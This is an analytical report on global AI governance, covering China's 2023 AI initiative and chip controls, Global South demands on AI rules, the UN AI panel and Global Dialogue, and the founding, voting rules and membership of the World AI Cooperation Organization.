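Only GAIGI uses the word "sovereignty". China did not insist on it even in the resolution it drafted, although both resolutions reaffirm the UN Charter, which includes the principle of sovereign equality. China could drop the word because the wording that replaced it gave each government similar freedom to choose its own rules. None of the texts gave outsiders a way to check how a government used that freedom.

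### Defence against chip controls or governance programme?

Many of the arguments about GAIGI are about whether China wrote it to resist American limits on advanced chips or to propose a way of governing AI. The United States had tightened those limits on 17 October 2023, the day before Xi's announcement. Rhodium Group's *All In* described the new package, which covered AI chips, supercomputing and chipmaking equipment, as more ambitious than the first controls of October 2022. According to the South China Morning Post, it also banned the less powerful chips that Nvidia had designed for Chinese customers after those first controls. The American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, said the rules focused on military uses and threats to national security.

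Chinese state media openly linked the initiative to the new controls. Global Times' *China launches Global AI Governance Initiative, offering an open approach* (2023) contrasted the initiative with an American "blockade" aimed at preserving hegemony. But the controls probably did not prompt the initiative, since the government is unlikely to have drafted its eleven clauses overnight.

China had complained about access to technology before the 2023 initiative. Huang, in *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance*, found the complaint in a Chinese position paper on AI ethics from November 2022, a month after the first chip controls. In July 2023 Zhang Jun, then China's UN ambassador, told the Security Council that "a certain developed country" was building exclusive clubs to seek technological hegemony. In the 2011 code of conduct and its 2017 cyber strategy, China had also objected to the abuse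 of supply chains, before the chip controls existed.

There is also good evidence that China was serious about the governance clauses. Huang noted that the proposals for risk-based testing resembled American, British and European proposals, and that China already had an auditing system and an incident database at home. He treated security as a third priority alongside access and sovereignty, and thought more concrete proposals might make co-operation easier. He also thought China was using the initiative to win favour with developing countries, many of which want better access to AI for their own reasons.

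A foreign ministry spokesperson said GAIGI "draws up blueprints for relevant international discussions and rule-making", according to Global Times. GAIGI contains no thresholds, timetable, budget or procedure for dealing with violations. Lu presents this as an advantage, describing GAIGI as an open, non-binding framework that sets only minimum standards and lets countries adapt it to their own needs.

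The main support for the defensive reading is the fourth clause, whose objections to exclusive groups and supply barriers closely match China's complaints about American policy. Chip controls do not explain why China also asked for risk testing, human control and action against terrorist misuse. China's later conduct suggests that it did not make safety commitments conditional on access to chips, at least when those commitments were non-binding. It joined the Bletchley Declaration two weeks after the United States tightened the controls, and co-sponsored the American resolution less than five months later, while the controls remained in place. A binding limit on its own frontier models would be a much larger concession, and China could cite the equal-rights clause to ask for access to chips in return.

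## What Global South governments ask of AI rules, 2023 to 2026

China presented its 2023 AI initiative as serving developing countries, but those governments have also made three requests of their own. They ask others not to interfere in how they govern AI, and they ask for an equal part in writing international rules and for access to compute, models and skills. These requests are easy to confuse, but an agreement could meet one without meeting another. For example, all states could have an equal part in negotiating a treaty that gives Malawi no computing power, or a company could sell Malawi cheap access to a model while leaving it no say in the rules for that model.

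Most of the evidence comes from joint statements, which show what a group could agree on but reveal little about how much each member cares.

### Interference by whom?

In July 2025 the leaders of BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, issued a statement calling for AI governance that respects sovereignty and operates under national regulatory frameworks and the UN Charter. They also supported each country's right to set AI rules within its jurisdiction. They put this under the heading of digital sovereignty, a year before China presented a principle with that name.

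The Group of 77, a coalition of more than 130 developing countries that issues its statements jointly with China, added a practical objection. It said in New York in May 2026 that no single model of AI governance suits everyone, and that common approaches should not impose standards many countries lack the capacity to implement (Group of 77, 2026). For example, a regulator with five employees cannot run the same model tests as Britain's AI Security Institute, even if its government agrees with them.

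These governments are mostly concerned about interference by foreign companies and by countries that write standards for others. The Group of 77 wanted AI companies to be more accountable and to follow national laws. In Geneva in July 2026, Zambia said that AI developers and suppliers should obey the laws of the countries where people use their technology, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. Zambia was speaking for the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, which it chairs with China. China's 2023 initiative has almost the same clause. Libya's leader, Mohamed Menfi, compared data to natural resources and objected to outsiders exploiting African data without benefit to Africans.

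None of these governments mentioned international inspectors, and some wanted stricter rules than exist now. In another statement in May 2026, the Group of 77 called voluntary approaches alone "insufficient to address systemic risks" and said countries should develop and use AI in a "verifiable" manner. Eswatini's prime minister, Russell Dlamini, told the Geneva meeting that voluntary principles were not enough. He asked for rules "that can be audited" and enforced both within countries and above the national level.

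These speakers were mostly worried about bias, surveillance, unsafe products for children and the loss of languages. Their support for audits shows that a government can ask for respect for its sovereignty and for enforceable international rules in the same speech, though they might still object to foreign officials examining a training run.

### The 118 countries outside seven initiatives

The best-known figure on unequal participation comes from an expert group that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, set up in October 2023. In the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the experts counted how many of the 193 UN members had joined seven AI initiatives outside the UN:

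- the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries (2019)
- the AI principles of the G20, a group of large economies (2019)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022 to 2024)
- the ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
- the G7 ministers' statement (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration (2023)
- the Seoul ministerial statement (2024).

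A country counted as a party if it had endorsed the relevant text itself. Membership of the European Union or the African Union was not enough. Seven countries, the members of the G7, were parties to all seven initiatives, and 118 were parties to none. The absent countries were concentrated in three of the UN's regional groups:

| UN regional group | Members | Parties to none of the seven | Share |
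|---|---|---|---|
| Western European and others | 29 | 0 | 0% |
| Eastern European | 23 | 1 | 4% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 | 76% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 | 81% |
| Africa | 54 | 48 | 89% |

The count of 118 depends heavily on which initiatives the experts chose. They left out regional initiatives, a 2021 recommendation on AI ethics by UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, and the two General Assembly resolutions of 2024. Almost every country took part in the UN texts, so including them would have brought the count close to zero. Removing the G7 statement, which only seven countries could join, would not have changed the count, because the G7 members had all endorsed other texts in the sample. The count is therefore a sound measure of absence from selective groups outside the UN.

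The 118 excluded countries are also mostly smaller or poorer, so the figure is a poor guide to the larger developing countries. Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are not among the 118 because they all joined the Bletchley Declaration. A signature is also weak evidence of influence, since a government may endorse a text that others wrote.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

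Developing countries wanted these discussions moved to the UN, and in August 2025 the General Assembly, without a vote, created two bodies for them. Its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) limits both bodies to non-military AI.

The first is a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and one of the two co-chairs must come from a developing country. The panel reviews existing research and writes a yearly report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". It cannot require companies or governments to provide information.

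The second is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of up to two days for governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups. Its two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, write a summary. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77, supported the resolution but warned others not to mistake the group's flexibility for a compromise on its main priorities (United Nations, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*).

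The consensus ended in February 2026, when Guterres proposed the panel's members and the United States asked for a recorded vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* quotes the US representative objecting "with sovereignty in mind" and calling both bodies a significant overreach of the UN's mandate. The Assembly appointed the experts by 117 votes to 2. Paraguay voted with the United States, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. According to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026), American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia, China and many developing countries.

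The United States used sovereignty as a reason to keep the UN out of AI, while the Group of 77 saw UN involvement as a way to protect its members' sovereignty. A negotiator therefore cannot predict which side of a dispute a government will take from its appeal to sovereignty alone.

The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. Guterres said 193 nations were taking part, but CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* counts delegations from 163 countries, still far more than at any earlier summit. Each country had three minutes to speak before the microphone switched off, while leaders and groups such as the Group of 77 had five.

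The panel warned in a preliminary report that safeguards could not keep pace with AI's growing capabilities, according to IISD, a think tank that follows UN negotiations. Guterres asked for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to "evaluate and verify risks". However, the co-chairs found agreement only on broader points. The four listed in UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* do not include baselines or verification. They are AI's promise for development, the divides between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for co-operation.

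The second Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027. Its co-chairs will consult governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities, which could be the first text that all members negotiate there. So far the Dialogue has given developing countries an equal chance to speak, but it has not involved writing rules.

### Access to compute, models and skills

The Group of 77 devotes more of its statements to access than to any other subject. In Geneva it called AI "first and foremost, a development issue" and said the Dialogue's success would depend on whether more developing countries gained knowledge, infrastructure, financing, technology and partnerships. It asked for permanent programmes that strengthen universities, research centres and regulators, rather than isolated training courses.

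*The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) reports that 37% of people in Africa use the internet, compared with 67% worldwide, and that the United States has almost half of the world's data centres. It also cites a forecast that training a leading model could cost a billion dollars by 2027. Menfi said in Geneva that Africa had fewer than 2% of the world's data centres.

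Countries asked for technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms" in the General Assembly's 2024 resolution on capacity-building, which China led. In May 2026 the Group of 77 asked for it on "concessional and preferential terms", which means below market prices, and asked governments to examine measures that restrict technology flows. BRICS leaders asked for access to AI's "critical components", a phrase that would naturally cover advanced chips. Neither group named the American chip controls, and their requests could also apply to Chinese export controls.

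The African Union (AU), whose 55 members include every African country, endorsed a Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy in July 2024. As Okolo and Raji describe it, the AU planned to increase the benefits of AI, build up infrastructure and expertise, reduce risks, and work with industry and other regions. It sorted the risks into four groups:

- environmental risks, such as electronic waste and data centres that threaten water supplies
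- risks from the systems themselves, such as bias and poor data protection
- structural risks, including unemployment and unequal access to AI
- risks to African values, such as disinformation and the loss of indigenous knowledge.

The AU thus treats lack of access as a risk in itself. In Okolo and Raji's account, none of the four groups covers losing control of an AI system or AI helping someone build weapons of mass destruction. The strategy is not binding, though they think it could lead to a binding African agreement. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) adds that the strategy sets standards for data sovereignty across the continent.

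In February 2026, India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the first summit in the series begun at Bletchley to be held in a developing country. Eighty-six countries, including the United States and China, signed the closing declaration, which called for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI. The Star's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) reports that the declaration contained voluntary initiatives and no concrete commitments to regulate. The number of signatories is therefore weak evidence of what those countries would accept in a treaty.

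In June 2026 a suspension cut off foreigners' access to the strongest models from the American AI company Anthropic. A hospital or bank abroad that depended on one of these models could lose it without breaking any rule. In Geneva the next month, the Group of 77 did not mention the suspension, but said that the next divide would be about the capacity to develop, govern and adapt AI as well as access to it. The group had already warned in May that developing countries "must not remain mere consumers" of AI, so its concern about capacity was not simply a reaction to the suspension.

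Losing access to American models would affect many users. They drew about 93% of visits to the main language-model websites in August 2025, and Chinese models about 6%, according to a RAND analysis reported by Third World Network. Models with openly published weights offer some protection, because nobody can withdraw a copy a user has already downloaded. BRICS leaders encouraged open-source development, and Lesotho told the Geneva meeting that open models reduce dependence.

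Funding is the least settled of these requests. Guterres said that private investment in AI infrastructure was nearly half a trillion dollars in the previous year, and called public spending on AI capacity in developing countries "a rounding error" by comparison. He planned to recommend a Global Fund for AI to the General Assembly. Even the Group of 77 asked only for "voluntary" financing, which would let rich countries support the idea without contributing money.

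### Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya and the Gulf

These governments can sign the same statement and want quite different things from it.

Brazil is especially worried about private power. Its president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, said at the 2025 BRICS summit that AI must not be a tool of manipulation "in the hands of millionaires" (D'Auria, *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few*). Brazil's Senate passed a broad AI bill in December 2024. For international rules, Brazil prefers to work through the UN.

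India also speaks for developing countries, but it has been more cautious about regulation and more willing to join American projects. At the time of the New Delhi summit, it joined Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on supply chains for AI and chips. The United Arab Emirates and El Salvador are also members, and El Salvador's vice-president cited the partnership in Geneva as proof of his country's commitment to open and responsible AI. Chinese officials would probably call Pax Silica an exclusive group.

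BRICS (2025) welcomed Indonesia as a member, but Indonesia had also supported the Seoul statement on severe AI risks. Indonesia readily uses its authority over foreign products. In January 2026 it temporarily blocked xAI's chatbot Grok because people were using it to make sexual images of others without their consent.

Kenya has gone furthest in working with Western governments on technical AI safety. In 2024 it co-founded an international network of AI safety institutes with the United States, Britain, Japan and others. A 2023 Kenyan bill would require licences for AI and robotics. Okolo and Raji report criticism that the bill is narrow and lacks effective enforcement.

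The Gulf states have money and energy but need chips. In 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced plans for a very large AI data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. Gulf governments can therefore get access to chips through bilateral deals, though the chips need American export licences. In May 2025 the Gulf Cooperation Council also agreed with China and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations to develop a joint framework for data security, according to the ITU.

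"Access" can therefore mean the newest chips in Abu Dhabi and something much more basic elsewhere, such as usable data. Lesotho told the Geneva meeting that many African countries have plenty of data, but in scattered records that AI systems cannot readily use. A global fund that bought only processors would do little for these countries.

### How far they follow Beijing

China co-chairs the Group of Friends, which has about 80 members, and speaks with the Group of 77, but Basu (2026) argues in *China's Pivot on Global AI* that it has not won developing countries' wholesale support. He found that these countries use some Chinese AI products and attend seminars on building AI capacity, but had not explicitly endorsed China's AI diplomacy or backed the institutions it proposed. He expects them to keep dealing with China, the European Union and the United States, as they have during a decade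 of Chinese and Russian diplomacy on cyber rules.

Basu also gives reasons why China may gain ground. Chinese equipment is often cheaper and easier to install, and companies such as Huawei are important to the AI infrastructure of several countries in Asia, Africa and Latin America. The United States has cut the staff and budget of its own cyber diplomacy. Democracies such as India and Indonesia increasingly shut down the internet or block content, though Basu attributes this mainly to domestic politics rather than to copying China.

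His claim about institutions needs updating because he published it in May 2026, two months before the first governments signed the agreement founding WAICO, China's new AI organisation. His broader argument fits the Geneva speeches. Eswatini asked for algorithms that respect human rights, and Lesotho asked for effective ways to obtain redress. The Group of 77 also called for AI to respect human rights, a phrase missing from the English text of China's 2023 initiative. However, China joined in that statement, so the statement is not evidence that the group disagrees with China.

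### Do they reject binding rules or unequal ones?

Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, offer a useful test. Many governments want a treaty that would ban some of these weapons and regulate others, with the same rules for every member. The UN's AI panel and Dialogue do not cover them, but the General Assembly has voted on resolutions about them:

| Vote | For | Against | Abstained |
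|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly, December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| General Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| The Assembly's First Committee, November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |

A majority this large must include most developing countries. In 2023, Russia, Belarus, Mali and India cast the four votes against. India argued that the right forum was the existing expert group in Geneva, which works by consensus and includes the main military powers. China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates abstained that year. In 2024 only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and in 2025 the United States joined Russia in opposition.

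None of these resolutions was binding. In the first, the Assembly asked for a report on governments' views, and in the second it arranged consultations. Regional statements are more direct evidence of what governments want. In February 2023 more than 30 Latin American and Caribbean states, including Brazil, called for urgent negotiations on a legally binding treaty, and West African states made a similar appeal in 2024. The Geneva expert group was due to hold its final session in September 2026, according to DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment April to June 2026* (2026).

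Most developing countries evidently do not object to binding rules as such. The reluctant ones include states with large armed forces or a strong interest in military technology, as do the reluctant states outside the Global South. But most supporters of a treaty have no advanced autonomous weapons to give up, whereas they do want more powerful civilian AI. Their support for a weapons ban is therefore limited evidence that they would accept restrictions on civilian AI.

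### What follows for the design of AI rules

The request for an equal part in making AI rules is most clearly an objection to rules written by a closed group of countries. The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), from an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, says that AI governance "cannot be decided by a handful of large economies alone". If the United States and China wrote a treaty and then asked everyone else to sign it, they would face the same objection, which is also the old complaint about unequal treaties.

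Small groups are still possible. Developing countries joined the Bletchley Declaration and Pax Silica when they had the chance. A small group could develop tests for dangerous models if other countries could later join, propose changes and vote on adopting them. Poorer governments would need help to take part. In April 2026, the Group of 77 asked for travel support just so these governments' representatives could attend the Dialogue.

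Costa Rica has proposed an easier first step, a minimum set of compatible practices by 2027, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026). These could include shared terms, comparable risk categories and common ways to report AI incidents. Countries could take part without giving outsiders access to their laboratories, but they would learn only what others chose to report.

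Capability freezes are harder to reconcile with the request for access. A ban on training any model larger than today's would make the present gap between countries permanent, and BRICS leaders claimed a right for every country to "benefit from, develop, and use AI". They also asked for prudence over artificial general intelligence (AI with broad human-level abilities), but they warned mainly that a few actors might control it.

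Such a ban would at first restrain American and Chinese companies far more than African ones, since few African governments or companies could pay for a billion-dollar training run. Negotiators could answer much of the objection by setting a review date, applying the limit to the use of existing models as well as to new training, and sharing compute and safe models that fall below the limit. A limit based on what a model can do would also be easier to defend than one based on which country trained it.

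The requests for access and non-interference both weigh against political conditions on the supply of AI. The Group of 77 wants access to be "equitable, affordable and non-discriminatory". A supplier could probably require every customer to protect a model's weights from theft, because that condition concerns safety and applies to all. A requirement to remove Chinese equipment, or to support Chinese positions at the UN, would be much harder to defend. Conditions can also be built into a product. Basu warns that a Chinese model might censor content about the right to protest wherever people use it. An American adviser at the New Delhi summit said that his government wanted the world to use American chips and software.

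Access would still need some conditions, so that suppliers could cut off a country that breaks a treaty on dangerous AI. The Non-Proliferation Treaty already links access to peaceful nuclear technology with inspection. For AI, negotiators could list the grounds for cutting off compute or models, require notice, and let a body in which developing countries have votes decide disputed cases. Without such terms, a government that accepted limits in return for access could lose the access and still be bound by the limits.

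## From action plan to World AI Cooperation Organization, 2025 to 2026

Developing countries wanted an equal part in writing AI rules and better access to the technology. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which was meant to offer both. The conference issued a thirteen-point action plan the same day. The first governments signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai a year later.

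### The 2025 action plan

The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) turns the broad clauses of China's 2023 initiative into a list of tasks. Respect for national sovereignty is one of its six guiding principles, and the plan mentions sovereignty again only in point eleven, which calls for a global system of digital governance that works mainly through the UN, complies with international law, and respects sovereignty and "developmental differences". The plan is milder than the 2023 text, which warned against interference in internal affairs and objected to exclusive groups and coercive measures. The closest it comes to those complaints is a request to "reduce and remove technology barriers".

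Most of the safety tasks are in point ten, under which countries should assess risks in good time, manage AI by category and tier, and build "a risk testing and evaluation system". They should also share information about risks and threats, prepare emergency responses, and explore ways to trace AI services to make them harder to misuse. As in 2023, China does not specify who should do the testing.

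Point twelve proposes something more specific, "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment". Mutual recognition normally means that countries accept each other's test results, so a model that had passed tests in China would not need the same tests again in Brazil. Foreign testers would not have to enter Chinese laboratories, and a small regulator could rely on work it could not do itself. But countries would have to trust each other's testing, which would be hardest for the United States and China. China also lists these platforms as help for developing countries, alongside training courses and joint laboratories, so it may not have had rival powers in mind.

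In point four, on infrastructure, China asks for "a unified computing power standard system". The aim is to build data centres that work together, but a common way of measuring compute would also help any treaty that limited it.

### Equal decisions and national security

In September 2025 the UN launched its Global Dialogue on AI Governance at a meeting in New York. In his speech there, *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, China's deputy foreign minister Ma (2025) set out five principles, beginning with sovereign equality. He said every country should be able to develop AI, help govern it and "contribute to the decision making" as an equal, and should share equally in the benefits. He added that AI governance cannot belong exclusively to wealthy nations. He did not say whether contributing to a decision means having an equal vote on it.

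Ma also called the UN the main channel for AI governance, and hoped that WAICO and the UN Dialogue would reinforce each other.

Xi Jinping gave the fullest statement of China's position on 17 July 2026, the day after the signing of the WAICO agreement. The speech, which appears in full in BRICS Africa Channel's *2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference & High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance* (2026), makes four proposals:

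- *Openness.* Countries should encourage open-source AI, share technology and put AI to use across the economy.
- *Security.* They should set up laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and keep AI "always under human control".
- *Culture.* AI should not erode the differences between civilisations.
- *Governance.* Countries should recognise the UN's important role, align their AI strategies, rules and technical standards, and agree on a global framework "at an early date".

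On security, Xi also asked countries to oppose defining national security too broadly in AI and "placing one country's security over that of others". Ma had made the first complaint in New York. Neither named a country, but the obvious target is the United States' limits on advanced chips, which it justifies on national security grounds.

Xi did not explain how to tell when a security measure goes too far. His objection works well against an export ban that one government imposes for its own protection, but less well against a common rule on, say, models that help people make biological weapons, because such a rule would protect every country. Other governments could also use the argument against China, whose laws on data and state secrets give officials wide discretion to withhold information on security grounds. If China cited national security to keep inspectors out of a civilian data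 centre, they could accuse it of overstretching the concept.

Xi also offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years, or roughly eight a year for each member of the Group of 77. He promised AI application centres with six regional groups, including the African Union and BRICS, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. None of the announcements included chips or computing power, which many of these governments want most.

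### What members agree to

In June 2026 the Chinese government said it was speeding up work on the new organisation, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026). The agreement was signed on 16 July. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter.

The most detailed account of the treaty is a legal commentary by Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean in Greece. It covers these articles:

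| Article | Subject | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Purposes | Make human-centred AI available to all; widen co-operation in a non-discriminatory environment; narrow the AI divide; address AI risks together |
| 3 | Functions | Civilian AI only. Match countries' needs with suppliers, build skills, align strategies, rules and technical standards, encourage open-source work, and support the UN process |
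| 5 and 6 | Organs | A Council of members, which takes decisions and elects its chair, and a Secretariat. The Council may create subsidiary bodies |
| 7 | Voting | Consensus first, then a two-thirds majority |
| 9 | Funding | Yearly contributions from members, gifts, and income from projects |
| 10 | Membership | Open to all states, with the Council's approval |
| 15 | Entry into force | Three ratifications |
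| 17 | Withdrawal | Written notice of at least one year |

Magliveras mentions no duty to report on AI systems, submit them to tests or admit inspectors. He also describes no penalties, though he notes that a departing member must still pay the contributions it owes. His commentary is a summary that skips several articles. In founding treaties such articles usually cover subjects like immunities and amendments, but one of them could contain a minor duty to report. A right of inspection would be so unusual in an organisation of this kind that a lawyer would be very unlikely to leave it out.

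WAICO therefore requires very little of a government that worries about interference. A member pays its share and chooses which programmes to join. Because of the civilian limit, it need not discuss its military AI, though it is less clear how the limit applies to a commercial model that an army could also use.

Magliveras thinks WAICO could still produce binding rules, perhaps as principles and guidelines that need no new treaty, but he cites no article that gives the Council this power. Article 3 lets WAICO align national rules and standards, which members could do through voluntary guidelines. The Council can also create subsidiary bodies, so it could set up a group on testing. That group would need each member's consent to test anything unless the treaty gave it more authority.

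WAICO's funding rules are unusually open. Members pay according to their contribution class in the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail, which has ten classes and an extra one for the least developed countries. The Council may also take a country's level of development into account. WAICO may also accept gifts from companies and individuals if the Council approves and the gift does not distort WAICO's purposes. An AI company could therefore help fund a body that works on standards for its own products, and the Council would have to decide whether the gift distorted those purposes.

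### How the votes work out

China's 2023 initiative called for consensus in AI governance, but one member cannot block WAICO's decisions indefinitely. Under Article 7, the Council can make decisions only when two-thirds of all members attend. If members cannot reach consensus "after every effort has been exhausted", a proposal passes with two-thirds of the members "present and voting".

With 29 members, the number that signed on the first day, a two-thirds quorum is 20. If only 20 members attend and all of them vote, a proposal needs 14 votes to reach a two-thirds majority.

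Magliveras gives the figure as 13 without showing his working. Rounding 13.33 down would produce it, as would starting from a quorum of 19. But 13 out of 20 is 65 per cent, less than two-thirds.

Thirteen votes can still be enough if a member abstains. The UN General Assembly does not count members that abstain as voting. If WAICO follows the same rule and one of the 20 members abstains, only 19 count as voting, and two-thirds of 19 is 12.67.

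Magliveras's example of three members, the minimum for the treaty to take effect, has the same problem. The quorum is then two, and he writes that one vote in favour could carry a decision. That is true only if the other member abstains. If both vote, both must agree, because one vote out of two is only half.

| Members | Quorum | Votes needed if only the quorum attends and all vote | The same, with one abstention | Votes needed if every member votes |
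|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 13 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 17 | 26 |

If all 38 members voted, 13 could block a proposal, but China could not block one alone. In the month it signed these terms, China also defended strict consensus at the UN cyber forum in New York. It may be more willing to accept majority voting in WAICO because it expects to be in the majority. It had demanded a higher threshold in the test-ban talks, where it expected to be in the minority.

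The quorum matters most at the start. The first Council has to adopt financial regulations and will presumably write its own rules of procedure, which should settle how abstentions count. If only three countries have ratified by then, any two of them can meet and make these decisions without the third.

### Who has signed and who has ratified

Before the ceremony, no country had formally announced that it would join. Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the signatories, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. The African and Asian signatories included South Africa, Kenya, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos.

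According to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam.

That makes 37, but by November the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members. Either another country signed later or the original 29 did not include China.

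The United States and the members of the European Union have not joined. Chinese accounts of the signing do not name India, but they name only some of the countries involved. The 38 founders are about a fifth of the UN's members. China's 2024 resolution on AI skills had more than 140 sponsors, many of which have not yet joined WAICO. Unlike sponsors of a resolution, WAICO members pay contributions.

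Countries that join the organization can still take part in Western-led projects. Kenya helped found the international network of AI safety institutes, and Indonesia supported the Seoul statement on severe AI risks.

Signing the agreement does not by itself make a country a full party. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). The text of the decision, published in Beijing Daily's *Decision on Ratifying the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026), is one sentence long and contains no reservations. Three days later a foreign ministry spokesperson said China was the first to ratify and would work to get the organisation running, with a focus on practical co-operation and training for the Global South. The Chinese business news service Yicai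 reported his remarks in *Foreign Ministry: China Is First to Ratify the Agreement* (2026).

Russia appears to be the second country to accept the agreement. Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin signed a decree accepting it, and the foreign ministry was to notify China, according to Vesti.ru's *Agreement Accepted on Creating a World Organisation for AI Cooperation*. Acceptance has the same legal effect as ratification.

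It is less certain whether the treaty is in force. Klerk.ru's *Russia Became a Co-founder of the World Organisation for AI Cooperation* gives 26 November 2026 as the start date for both the agreement and the Russian decree. If the agreement took effect that day, a third country must have ratified it, but the Chinese and Russian reports name none. The date more likely applies only to the decree.

### Fifteen AI bodies compared

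A month before the signing, a group of researchers tried to measure how WAICO would differ from existing AI bodies. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared fifteen international bodies, laws and statements. They scored how much each one emphasises several principles, giving 0, 0.5 or 1 for each, and combined five of the scores in a formula:

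orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

A positive result means more emphasis on sovereignty and development, and a negative one more on rights and safety. They also scored how widely each body admits members, from 0 for a closed club to 1 for one open to every state. These are seven of the fifteen:

| Body or text | Orientation | Breadth of membership |
|---|---|---|
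| WAICO, as proposed | +2.0 | 1.00 |
| BRICS statement on AI governance | +2.0 | 0.40 |
| China's 2023 initiative | +1.5 | 1.00 |
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | +1.0 | 1.00 |
| UN Global Dialogue and scientific panel | 0.0 | 1.00 |
| Bletchley summit | −1.0 | 0.60 |
| EU AI Act | −2.0 | 0.33 |

Guey and colleagues conclude that WAICO would fill a gap, since no working international body both admitted all states without a test of values and focused on development. This is a fair description of how China presented WAICO, but the numbers are weak evidence.

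The formula has three positive terms and two negative ones, so a text with full marks for everything would score +1 rather than zero. It also treats safety as the opposite of sovereignty, although a government may want both. WAICO's +2.0 means it got at most one point out of two for rights and safety combined, but the total does not show how the point was split. The gap also depends partly on how the texts are grouped. UNESCO's recommendation, for example, is also open to all and scores above zero, but the researchers place it near the centre because it emphasises human rights.

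They did the scoring themselves and acknowledge that they had not formally tested whether other people would give the same scores. Four of the five work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. They had to judge WAICO by China's announcements, but could judge several other bodies by negotiated legal texts. At the time, WAICO got one point out of five on whether it had the machinery of an organisation, such as a budget and voting rules. The agreement now supplies most of that, at least on paper.

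The paper also made three testable predictions. Two fit the evidence so far: developing countries would make up most of WAICO's membership, and the agreement would set no political conditions for joining. The third was that WAICO would overlap little with the Global Partnership on AI, a mostly Western group that refers to shared democratic values, but at least two WAICO signatories, Brazil and Serbia, belong to both.

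### What is WAICO for?

Supporters mainly argue that too few countries have a say in AI. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative. "Every nation needs a seat at the table", he said, as quoted in *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) by KBC, Kenya's public broadcaster. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, thought WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping global AI.

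*Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao, 2026), a report by researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, warns that developing countries could remain suppliers of data, buyers of products and followers of other people's rules. It favours helping them build lasting abilities of their own, including tools to evaluate safety, over selling them equipment or running short courses. By that standard, the 5,000 training places are a modest start. *Global AI Governance Depends on Action* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Economic Daily, argues that co-operation is urgent because governance is fragmented and lags behind the technology.

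Michael Caster, who heads the China programme at ARTICLE 19, an organisation that campaigns for freedom of expression, sees a different purpose in WAICO. In *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert views from CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, he argues that China's version of multilateralism rests on cyber sovereignty, which he calls "functionally unencumbered by international human rights law". He thinks WAICO can spread this approach without replacing other forums, by training officials, setting technical standards and building networks until members treat Chinese practice as normal and promote it elsewhere. He wants European governments to pay attention, particularly because Serbia signed, though he thinks China's bid for leadership is so far more aspiration than achievement.

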